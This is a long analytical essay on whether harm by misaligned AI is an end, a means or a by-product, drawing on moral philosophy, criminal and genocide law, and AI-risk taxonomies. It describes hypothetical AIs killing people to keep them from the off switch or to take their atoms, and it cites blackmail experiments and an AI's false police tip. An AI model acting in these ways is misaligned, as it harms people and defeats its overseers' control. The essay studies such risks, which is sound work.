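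The other disadvantage is that the fourth kind classifies goals, while the original three classify harms. An AI that wants everyone to smile could kill the surgeons who try to undo its work, which is harm as a means, and poison a river while making surgical equipment, which is a by-product. "Distorted" is therefore best used to describe what the AI wants, while the tests still apply to each harm it causes along the way. The fourth kind is a better guide than either of the other two labels to what the AI will do to the people its goal is about.

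### Could a near miss be worse than indifference?

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik worries that getting alignment almost right, which he calls a near miss, could be worse than failing completely. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create minds that can suffer. But an AI asked to fill the universe with happy creatures might, if its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, create enormous numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik's worst case is an AI that understands human values perfectly but has the sign reversed, as in the accident at OpenAI. He regards both examples as oversimplified.

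Good intentions have caused similar harm before. Some Buddhists buy captive animals and release them as an act of mercy. Hunters now trap animals so that people can pay to free them, and many of the animals are injured or die. This trade wouldn't exist if nobody cared about animals, though Tomasik presumes that concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it creates.

Tomasik also gives a rough calculation. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, teaching AIs to oppose suffering can prevent at most that millionth. A reversed sign would produce the maximum amount, so if its probability were above one in a million, the expected harm would outweigh the benefit. He calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on the conclusion. The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody does alignment research, and zero if the research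 succeeds perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. He suggests studying how to avoid near misses rather than just doing more or less alignment research.

He is also not sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might simulate people in agony if the results were useful, whereas a nearly aligned one might refuse. A nearly aligned AI might also misunderstand which systems can feel, and so create fewer minds that suffer.

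Another reply is that even partial concern makes people more likely to survive, and Christiano and Greenblatt expect that a very slight preference could be enough. But they have in mind an AI that gives a little weight to what people actually want, which Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish from an AI with some of the right values and others missing. A billionth of the universe could support a flourishing civilisation if it were used for people's real welfare, but an AI pursuing a distorted version of that welfare could use a much larger share and create a great deal of misery.

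The disagreement depends on how bad the miserable lives would be and how many people would live them, as some invented figures show. Suppose an indifferent AI always kills everyone, while a partly concerned AI gives people decent lives 30% of the time, keeps them in misery 10% of the time and kills them the other 60%. If death counts as zero, partial concern is better unless a miserable life is more than three times as bad as a decent life is good. But if the AI also creates new people, and a thousand times as many people live in the miserable case as in the decent one, partial concern is worse even if each miserable life is only 1% as bad as a decent life is good.

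## How does moral philosophy divide intended from foreseen harm?

Philosophers divided harm into ends, means and by-products long before AI existed, to work out when a person may knowingly do something that kills others. They still disagree about whether the division can be used to decide this.

### Bentham's kinds of intention

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew almost the same division in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). His example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow during a stag hunt. Bentham imagines several states of mind Tyrrel might have been in.

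| What Tyrrel has in mind | Bentham's term for the killing | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| He hates the king and wants the pleasure of destroying him | Ultimately intentional | An end |
| He wants to rob the king's body | Mediately intentional | A means |
| He aims at a stag, sees that he is as likely to kill the king, and shoots anyway | Obliquely intentional | A by-product |
| He doesn't think of the king's death, or sees no danger of it | Unintentional | A by-product |

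For Bentham, an effect is directly intentional if the prospect of it was a link in the chain of causes that led the person to act. It is ultimately intentional if that prospect would have been enough without any further result. It is mediately intentional if it moved the person only because it seemed to lead to something else. This is nearly the same as asking whether an AI would still want the harm if the harm brought nothing else. An effect is obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of it played no part in the decision. (Criminal lawyers later borrowed the term, but usually reserve it for results that someone foresees as practically certain.)

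Bentham asks what moved the person to act, whereas the first of the two tests is whether the agent's goals would fare worse without the harm, so the two can classify the same harm differently. Delaney's *The Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that a bomber who kills civilians as a side effect might be a sadist, while one who aims at civilians might regret it. Similarly, an AI might run a plant for its output and also be glad that the waste heat kills people. If it would have run the plant the same way anyway, Bentham would call the deaths oblique. The first test counts them as an end, because the AI gets less of what it wants if the people survive. Here the first test better predicts what the AI will do next, since such an AI would turn down free shielding that would save them.

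Bentham did not claim that any of these intentions was worse than the others. He thought people who call an intention good or bad are really judging its consequences or the motive behind it. An older tradition holds that the difference between intended and foreseen harm matters morally in itself.

### The doctrine of double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this tradition to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of killing in self-defence. Augustine had condemned such killing. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, and that a person who fights off an attacker may intend only to save their own life, while the attacker's death is "beside the intention". He still required the defender to use no more force than necessary.

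Later writers turned this into a general rule, the doctrine of double effect. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if the act meets four conditions.

1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is a serious enough reason to allow the bad one.

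The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that people who foresee such harm must accept some risk or loss themselves in order to reduce it.

The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) uses a version in which both pilots are fighting in a just war and drop the same bombs on the same military facility, which stands next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber chose the facility because an explosion there will demolish the hospital, and he hopes the deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. The doctrine of double effect forbids the terror bomber's attack but allows the tactical bomber's if the military gain is large enough. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) explains that almost any modern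 war kills civilians, so unless some such distinction holds, it is hard to condemn terrorism without also condemning every war.

### A line in a different place

The doctrine of double effect groups harm as an end with harm as a means, because both are intended, and distinguishes them from harm that is a foreseen by-product. The usual reassurance that AI won't hate us concerns only harm as an end, so it doesn't rule out harm as a means or a by-product.

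| Kind of harm | Under double effect | In the usual reassurance about AI |
|---|---|---|
| An end | Intended, so forbidden | Malicious, so unlikely |
| A means | Intended, so forbidden | Not malicious |
| A by-product | Foreseen, so sometimes permissible | Not malicious |

As McMahan notes, hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong to harm innocent people as an end. Philosophers therefore use the doctrine of double effect mainly to separate means from by-products, a distinction the reassurance leaves out. Muehlhauser obscured the same distinction by calling human extinction a "side effect". Under the doctrine, an AI that takes people apart for their atoms is like the terror bomber because it harms people as a means.

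The two lines are compatible, because one concerns what could justify a harm and the other concerns which motives an AI is likely to have. But double effect gives no reason to think better of a machine because it would kill without malice, though a reader may do so.

The doctrine doesn't excuse by-products either. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. She compares them with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil because they need the work. The gravediggers intend the deaths and the merchants don't, but Foot says law and morality treat both as murderers. She says supporters of the doctrine can agree, because earning a living is not a serious enough reason to poison people. An AI that boils the oceans to make paperclips resembles the merchants and, like them, fails the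 fourth condition. If it would not give up even two units of output to shield people, it also fails Walzer's requirement.

### Foot's alternative

Foot once accepted the doctrine because it seemed to explain a pair of cases. In one, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge punishes someone for a crime, and the judge can save them only by framing and executing an innocent man. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workmen onto a track with only one. Both choices are between one life and five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man. According to the doctrine, this is because only the judge's plan requires someone to die.

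She came to prefer a different explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible. The judge would injure one man to help others.

Foot compares the two explanations by imagining a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would help no one, so it is a side effect, and double effect seems to allow it for the sake of five lives. Foot thinks the hospital may not do this, and her own rule explains why. She concludes that the difference between direct and oblique intention plays "only a quite subsidiary role" in such cases, though she admits that we may find using someone especially revolting.

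If Foot is right, an AI that made a cancer cure in a factory whose fumes killed a town would be doing something wrong, even though the deaths did not help it. Her rule counts it as injury whether an AI kills people with its waste heat, for their atoms or to stop them from switching it off. The rule would treat an AI differently if it only declined to rescue people from a danger it had not created.

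### People as resources and people as obstacles

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a revised version of double effect. He distinguished two kinds of harm as a means: those in which the agent benefits from the victims' presence and those in which the agent gets them out of the way. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, calls these exploitative and eliminative.

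We can tell exploitative harm from eliminative harm by asking how the agent would have fared if the victims had never been there. An AI that wants people's atoms or labour would have been worse off without them, so the harm is exploitative. An AI that kills people to keep them from its off switch would have done at least as well without them, so the harm is eliminative. The terror bomber is an exploiter because he needs the children's deaths to frighten the government. Kyle, the executive in Anthropic's blackmail experiments, was an obstacle, but a model that threatened his children to make him cooperate would have been exploiting the children.

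Quinn suggested that exploitation is harder to justify than elimination. *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants*, a commentary on Seth Lazar's book *Sparing Civilians*, calls this the standard line. Quinn's reason is that an exploiter presumes other people are available for the exploiter's purposes. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms describes an AI that hates no one but acts as if people were available for its purposes.

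Even if exploitation is worse, elimination may still be very hard to justify. McMahan imagines someone fleeing from a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge where an innocent hiker is standing. Shaking the bridge to throw the hiker off would be eliminative, and McMahan thinks it would be wrong. People who can switch off a dangerous AI are likewise innocent obstacles to it.

Sophia Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, doubts that a bad attitude to others can explain why an action is wrong. She describes a surgeon who could save five patients by taking one person's organs. He would happily do it, but he refrains because a senior colleague would disapprove and he wants a promotion. He regards that person as a supply of organs, yet he does the right thing. Reibetanz concludes that Quinn's reason may be suitable for judging people's character, but not their actions.

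### Can an AI take someone's atoms without intending the death?

The problem of closeness arises again here, because one could say that an AI that dismantles people for their carbon intends only to get the carbon. Foot mocks a similar excuse in a story about explorers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They blow him out with dynamite and explain that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that even the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over.

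If we describe intentions this narrowly, almost nobody intends a death, and double effect condemns very little. Foot suggests treating whatever is very close to the agent's aim as part of it, but she asks how close is close enough. McMahan illustrates the difficulty with someone whose only defence against a killer is a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends to stop the attacker but not to kill him. But burning him to death is at least as close to stopping him as killing civilians is to making them seem dead, so a rule loose enough to permit her defence may permit terror bombing too.

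Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, separates effects that an action merely causes from those that it constitutes. Covering farmland with solar panels causes people to starve, but taking a living person's body apart for its carbon constitutes their death, so an AI that intends to dismantle the body plausibly intends the death. By the same reasoning, an AI that rewires people to approve of everything would intend the loss of their judgement, because the rewiring constitutes that loss. The distinction helps less with the terror bomber, because seeming dead does not constitute being dead.

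Quinn tried to avoid the question. His version of the doctrine counts harm as direct if it results from deliberately involving the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. The agent does not have to want the harm or anything close to it. An AI that uses people's bodies therefore harms them directly, whether or not it intends their deaths, and so does one that works people to exhaustion. The definition of instrumental harm follows Quinn in covering harm from using people. Bentham's definition would not cover the workers' exhaustion, because the prospect of it is not part of the AI's reason for making them work.

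Quinn's version covers too many cases, however. In McMahan's example, a nephew sends his wealthy uncle out in the rain to roll up the car windows, at a one-in-a-million risk that lightning will kill him, and lightning does kill him. The nephew involved his uncle in a plan and the uncle died as a result, but it would be absurd to class this with terror bombing. Quinn could reply that his doctrine applies only to acts that violate someone's rights. But then it also doesn't condemn a second nephew, who sends his uncle on the same errand in the hope that lightning will kill him and leave the nephew his inheritance.

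Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that Quinn's wording can also miss cases. Suppose a terror bomber aims at a school but hits a hospital. What he intended for the children in the school never happened, so it did not contribute to the deaths in the hospital. Quinn's wording therefore makes the harm indirect, even though the bomber is no better than one who hits his target.

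Some philosophers think Quinn's approach is worth keeping despite such cases. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defend a secular version in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), in which direct harm needs a stronger justification than indirect harm but is not always wrong. The disputed cases matter less for AI than in ethics, because an AI that dismantles people will seek out their bodies whether or not it strictly intends their deaths.

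### Does intention decide what is permissible?

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejects the doctrine at a more basic level. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb the facility beside the hospital. Under the doctrine, the answer depends on what he would intend. Thomson, whom McMahan quotes, finds this "queer" because the pilot would have to decide by examining his own mind. She thinks he should look at the facts about the target, the children and the war. T. M. Scanlon similarly denies that a bad intention makes an otherwise permissible action impermissible. He thinks a bad intention can show a fault in someone's reasoning, which is a separate criticism.

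McMahan replies that few defenders of the doctrine expect anyone to decide what they may do by inspecting their intentions. People who want to act rightly usually settle what is permissible before they form an intention. The terror bomber has already formed his, and he needs to know whether he may drop the bombs for that reason. Thomson would agree that frightening the enemy does not justify killing children.

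Frances Kamm presses the objection from the victims' side. The children die in either attack, so they seem to have no grounds for objecting to the pilot's reasons. McMahan answers with a case in which a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You may let the man die, because you could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. Shooting him yourself a moment earlier, to preserve his organs for patients who need them, would leave him no worse off. Yet it seems wrong even to critics who think intention is irrelevant, so they must accept that a fact about the agent, here whether you kill or let die, can matter when the outcome for the victim is the same.

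This reply weakens the objection but doesn't establish the doctrine, because killing might matter in a way that intention doesn't. McMahan himself says that by 2009 the doctrine had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers.

Some evidence also suggests that people judge intention partly by whether they approve of the action. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many of us may feel that this person intended the death, but that someone who diverted the trolley to save five people did not. Yet the workman's death doesn't help save the flower or the five people. Likewise, an AI that kills people with fumes from a paperclip factory may seem more murderous than one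 that kills them with fumes from a medicine factory, although the deaths are a by-product in both cases.

### Prediction without blame

Most of these arguments are about what an agent may do and what it deserves blame for. They may not apply to an AI, since it is unclear whether an AI can have duties or deserve blame. But the distinction between intended and foreseen harm also predicts what an agent will do if the harm fails to happen, whether or not it is a moral agent.

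An agent that intends a harm adjusts its behaviour to bring it about. Foot's tram driver doesn't do this. If the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, the driver "does not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge needs his victim dead, so if the man proves hard to hang, the judge must find another way to kill him. Fischer and colleagues describe a man who expects drunk drivers to kill his enemy but waits nearby in a car to run him over if they don't.

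Foot denied that this defends the doctrine, because it shows only that intended harm is more certain to happen. She wanted to know whether intention matters when the harm is equally certain. The difference in certainty matters to anyone trying to survive an AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in ten finds shelter from whatever an AI does. If the harm is a by-product, 800 million of the world's 8 billion people survive for as long as their shelters hold. If the AI needs them dead and attacks twice more, killing nine in ten of the remaining people each time, 8 million are left.

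The prediction also distinguishes harm as an end from harm as a means, which double effect does not. The judge would call off the hanging if the rioters went home, since it would no longer serve his purpose. Tyrrel would have had no such reason to put down his bow if he hated the king.

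## How would criminal law classify the three kinds of harm?

For most serious crimes, a criminal court has to decide what was in the defendant's mind as well as what the defendant did. It has to reach a verdict even though philosophers still disagree about whether intended harm is worse than foreseen harm.

### Four states of mind

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a model criminal law for US states to adapt. Scott England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) counts 25 states whose rules on a person's state of mind were influenced by the Code. The Code distinguishes four states of mind that a person may have about a result such as a death. The last column follows the Code's chapter on killing, *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*.

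| State of mind | The person's attitude to the death | Kind of harm | Crime under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Their conscious object is to cause it | An end or a means | Murder |
| Knowledge | They are aware that it is practically certain | A by-product | Murder |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | A by-product | Manslaughter, or murder in cases of extreme indifference |
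| Negligence | They should be aware of such a risk, but aren't | A by-product | Negligent homicide |

Harm as an end and harm as a means both count as purpose, because in both cases the person is trying to cause the harm. Ward and colleagues mention someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance. The deaths on board are a by-product, since the plan would work just as well if everyone survived. But the bomber knows that people will die, so this is murder too. If the AI on the island were a person, it would be guilty of murder in all three versions.

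Suppose instead that the plant's heat had only a one in ten chance of killing the residents. Ignoring that risk would be reckless, and a reckless killing is normally manslaughter. It becomes murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Refusing to use 2 out of 1,000 units of output to protect a whole population would probably show such indifference.

The table simplifies one case. Working people to death is classed here as harm as a means, but an AI that did this would want their work rather than their deaths. Under the Code, it would therefore kill them knowingly or recklessly, not purposely.

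### Virtual certainty in English law

English murder law has no separate category for knowledge, but it extends "intention" to cover results that someone foresees as virtually certain. Lawyers call this oblique intention, after Bentham. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him.

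The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Lord Steyn wrote that referring to a substantial risk had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. He approved an earlier rule, under which "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Juries need this rule only when the defendant was not aiming at the result. According to Oxford University Press's *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, a person who sets a fire to kill someone intends the death even if he thinks the plan will probably fail.

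Lord Steyn admitted that the rule might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the team trying to defuse it, because that death was not virtually certain. He thought a manslaughter conviction would be adequate, since it can carry a life sentence. An AI that ran a one in ten risk of killing the islanders would be in the same position.

Virtual certainty also lets courts avoid much of the problem of closeness. An AI that dismantles people for their carbon knows they will die, so a court could find an intention to kill without deciding whether their deaths were part of the AI's aim.

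English law goes further in one way, because intending to cause really serious injury is enough for murder. Someone who paralysed people's faces to make them smile could be guilty of murder if any of them died, even without having expected any deaths.

### Murder and genocide

Murder law mostly doesn't distinguish killing as an end from killing as a means. A sadist who kills for pleasure and a burglar who kills a witness are both murderers, though a judge may consider their motives at sentencing. Where a crime requires a purpose, a conditional purpose is generally enough under the Model Penal Code, so an AI that planned to kill the islanders only if they reached for the switch would still have the purpose of killing them.

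Genocide requires a more specific aim. The 1948 Genocide Convention, quoted in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent* (Greenawalt, 1999), classifies killing and certain other acts as genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". On the prevailing interpretation, the perpetrator must choose victims because they belong to the group and must want to destroy the group itself.

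Suppose the islanders are the last members of an ethnic group. If the AI kills them with waste heat, it knows that the group will disappear but isn't trying to destroy it, so on the prevailing interpretation this is not genocide. If it kills them over the off switch, it wants every one of them dead, but it would have killed any other residents for the same reason. Even an AI that killed everyone on Earth out of hatred for humanity might be guilty of murder but not genocide, because humanity is not a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

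Greenawalt argues that in defined situations, knowledge should be enough for genocide. A soldier may shoot villagers because he was ordered to, knowing that the campaign will destroy their people but not caring whether it does. Ambos (2009) would require leaders and mid-level commanders to have the purpose of destroying the group, but would require those below them only to know of the genocidal context. The practical argument for such changes is that purpose is hard to prove. Broka-Kovalevska (2025) notes that this is especially true when a state organises the violence. The objection is that the changes might remove what distinguishes genocide from other mass killing.

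On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice revived this debate by ruling, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Amos (2026), in *The Court Finally Said the Word*, reports that no international court had ever found that a state had committed genocide. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court inferred intent from evidence such as hate speech, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages and the scale of the violence, then considered whether anything else could explain Myanmar's conduct.

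Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, complains that people often confuse three questions: how strong the proof must be, when a court may infer intent from conduct, and whether intent means purpose or knowledge. On the first question, the Court still demands "fully conclusive" evidence. Marko Milanovic, in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), finds that much of the Court's discussion of how to define intent restates orthodox positions, so the Court doesn't seem to have replaced purpose with knowledge.

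In *The Only Reasonable Inference*, Klamberg (2026) explains that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but need not be the perpetrator's only intent. An army can intend both to drive a people out and to destroy them. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) object that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

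Harvard University's *"Intention and Genocide": A New Article by Frances Kamm* (2025) describes the philosopher's proposed way to separate such aims. Suppose an army says it is shelling a town only to destroy enemy weapons. If the commanders would have some reason to call off or change the attack if the shells would destroy the weapons but leave the residents unharmed, they were also aiming at the residents. This test is close to the first of the two tests for AI, and it doesn't require a confession.

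### Defining intention for a machine

Computer scientists have tried to make this kind of test precise enough to apply to a machine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted had they been unable to affect it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would plant the bomb even if it couldn't affect her, so he doesn't intend her death.

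The simple idea fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, because it would kill Sibella, and vice versa. The simple idea would therefore imply that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that together make up the reason for acting, which here contains both deaths.

Ward and colleagues build on this work. Leaving out some refinements for chance events, their definition works as follows.

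1. Work out how much the chosen action is worth to the agent, given its beliefs and goals.
2. Take another action that the agent could have chosen, and work out how much it would be worth if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.
3. If the other action is now at least as good, the agent intended the outcome.
4. If no single outcome is enough, try sets of outcomes, and count a set only if every outcome in it is needed.

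On the island, the outcome is the residents' deaths and the other action is to spare them.

| Case | Value if the AI doesn't spare them | Value if it spares them | Value of trying to spare them if they will die anyway | Does it intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Waste heat | 1,000 | 998 | 998 | No |
| (b) Off switch | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | Yes |
| (c) Wish to harm | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,300 | Yes |

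In (a), shielding people who will die anyway uses 2 units, so the AI would rather not shield them. In (b), an AI that knew a disease was about to kill the residents could leave them alone and lose nothing. In (c), the disease would cause the harm the AI wants without the AI doing anything.

The definition separates by-products from the other two kinds of harm, but not ends from means. To separate those, we can instead make it certain that nobody will use the switch. Sparing the residents is then worth 1,000 units in (b), the same as killing them, but in (c) it is still worth 300 units less than killing them.

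The result can depend on which other actions we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who saves one person instead of two because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. He intended to save a life if we compare this only with doing nothing, but he also intended to save his shoes if we include the option of saving the two. Similarly, the AI in (a) intends to produce output if we compare running the plant only with closing it. If we include the option of shielding the residents, it also intends to save 2 units by not shielding them.

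The definition is also narrower than criminal law. It covers only what lawyers call direct intent, so it leaves out by-products that are certain to happen. An AI that takes people apart for their carbon also wouldn't intend their deaths under this definition, because it wouldn't get the carbon if they died of something else. A court would need to add a rule about knowledge, as the Model Penal Code and *Woollin* do.

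### What happened when researchers tested GPT-4?

Ward and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. By the definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

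The researchers then added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys first, and moved on to bananas once the user said "monkey". Getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore an intended means.

These are a few conversations with a model from 2023, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how reliable it is. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent's behaviour correctly reveals its intentions if the agent always chooses what is best by its own goals, however the situation changes, and never changes its behaviour unless it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions only roughly. A small change in wording can alter what a model does for reasons unrelated to the outcome being tested, as may have happened with the question about explosives.

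### Prediction and guilt

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that GPT-4 intended anything in the legal sense. The Model Penal Code uses the terms "conscious object" and "aware", whereas the tests show only that the system's output changes when its situation changes. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so a crude version of the test would imply that it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition can apply to a very broad range of systems, but they consider it more appropriate for systems that we can more accurately describe as rational agents.

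This is enough to predict what an AI will do. Someone deciding whether to give up the off switch or offer free shielding needs to know how the AI would respond, which doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. Punishing the AI would be different, because whether it has a mind is part of what is in dispute. Courts also infer intent from conduct, as the judges did with Myanmar, but they can take for granted that soldiers and generals have minds.

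### Who is responsible when an AI does harm?

Under the Model Penal Code, a "person" can be a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. The definition doesn't mention machines, and the Code defines an act as a bodily movement. If an AI killed someone today, prosecutors would have to look for a person or company to charge.

Prosecutors would have to prove the state of mind of the person or company they charged, which may be very different from the AI's. Suppose an AI kills an engineer to stop her from switching it off. Under the formal definition of intent, the AI intends her death. But its developer may only have ignored a known risk that it would attack someone, which is recklessness, or failed to notice a risk that a reasonable developer would have seen, which is negligence. A killing that would be murder if a person had done it might lead only to a conviction for negligent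 homicide, or to no conviction at all.

The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose the law makes it a crime to knowingly send the police a false report. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it, and the company took more than two months to discover it. Victims of an AI may have a better chance in a civil court, which can order a company to pay damages for carelessness or a defective product without finding that anyone intended the harm.

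## Do published classifications of AI catastrophe agree on the lines?

An AI and its developer can have different states of mind about the same death, so anyone who classifies AI catastrophes by intent has to decide whose intent counts. Researchers disagree about this, and about whether harm that an agent foresees but doesn't want is intentional. But the main published classifications all leave out the distinction between harm as an end and harm as a means.

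### Classifications based on what people intended

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts AIs by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and by the cause, which can be people acting on purpose, people's mistakes, the environment, or the AI changing itself. "On purpose" refers only to people. An AI might kill people to protect itself, to prevent them from building a rival, or to make the world simpler to model. Yampolskiy lists all of these under mistakes, although the AI would be killing deliberately.

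One of his examples is an AI that was meant to cure cancer but tries to cause as much of it as possible, because a sign in its goal was reversed. The classification treats the cause as deliberate if a hacker reversed the sign, as a mistake if a programmer did it by accident, and as environmental if a cosmic ray flipped the relevant bit in the computer's memory. The AI has the same goal in each case, so the classification is useful for deciding what to protect the AI from, but not for predicting what it will do.

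Yampolskiy considers AI that people deliberately make malevolent the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because its designers can also include every other kind of fault. Such an AI might well harm people as an end, but it would not be misaligned in the sense used here, because its developers would have intended its goals.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, also focus on the people who create the technology. Their first type of risk is one for which no single group is mainly responsible. If one group is responsible, the type depends on what that group expected and wanted:

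- The AI has a much bigger impact than its creators expected.
- They expected a big impact, but it turns out worse than they expected.
- They foresee harm and accept it as a side effect of something else, such as profit. Critch and Russell call this "willful indifference".
- Criminals intend the harm.
- A state intends the harm.

The AI's motives don't affect the classification. Suppose a company builds the AI on the island and expects it to do a great deal of good. The residents' deaths are "worse than expected" whether the AI's waste heat kills them, the AI kills them to avoid being switched off, or it kills them because it wants to harm them. If the company foresaw the deaths and went ahead for profit, all three cases become willful indifference, because the deaths are a by-product for the company even if the AI wants them for their own sake.

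The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) likewise treats malice as something people have. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability.

### Classifications that include the AI's state of mind

Shah and colleagues would count all three versions of the island story as misalignment if the AI knows that it is causing harm its developers don't want. They use "know" very broadly, to mean that the AI could in principle predict the reason for the harm from information in the system or its training, even if it couldn't put that reason into words. By contrast, an AI that jokes about death has made a mistake if nobody told it that the user was at a funeral.

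This grouping separates by-products that the AI foresees from those it doesn't, but puts the foreseen ones together with ends and means. Shah and colleagues group risks this way because the groups need different safeguards. They say the groups overlap and many real cases will be mixtures. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

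*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from other classifications. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues began with Yampolskiy's scheme and revised it until it fitted their collection. For each risk, they record whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

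In this classification, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An AI that expects its waste heat to kill people therefore kills them intentionally, much as it would under the English rule on virtual certainty. By this standard, 35% of the risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the rest are unclear. These figures reflect which risks people have written about, not how likely those risks are. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

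*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classifies suffering on an astronomical scale, whether or not AI is involved. Baumann calls such suffering incidental if it results from otherwise desirable activities, agential if an agent causes it deliberately, and natural if it comes from natural processes, as wild animal suffering does. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published the typology, discusses both sadistic leaders and wartime threats under agential risks. A sadist wants the suffering as an end, but someone who carries out a threat to make an enemy surrender uses it as a means.

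The boundary with incidental suffering is less clear. In its summary of the scheme, the careers charity 80,000 Hours includes indifference to other groups among the causes of agential risks, although indifference typically causes harm as a by-product. Factory farming is also hard to place. The suffering seems incidental because farmers don't want it, but they are using the animals, which makes it harm as a means under the definition used here.

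Finally, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI could lead to omnicide, the death of all or almost all humans. It classes an omnicide as unintentional if there was no intent to kill, and sorts the rest by whether states, institutions, individuals or an AI intended the killing.

The last column of the table shows how each scheme would classify deaths from waste heat that the AI foresees but its developers don't.

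| Classification | Whose intention counts | Ends and means | Deaths from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | People who build, alter or use the AI | Not separated | By mistake |
| Critch and Russell | The AI's creators | Together | Worse than expected |
| Shah and colleagues | The user's and the AI's | Together | Misalignment |
| Slattery and colleagues | The human's or AI's that causes the risk | Together | Intentional |
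| Baumann | Any agent's | Together | Incidental |
| Critch and Tsimerman | People's or the AI's | Together | Unintentional |

The same deaths count as intentional in one scheme and unintentional in another, so someone who adds up "intentional" risks from several publications may be counting different things.

### Testing the omnicide categories on their own stories

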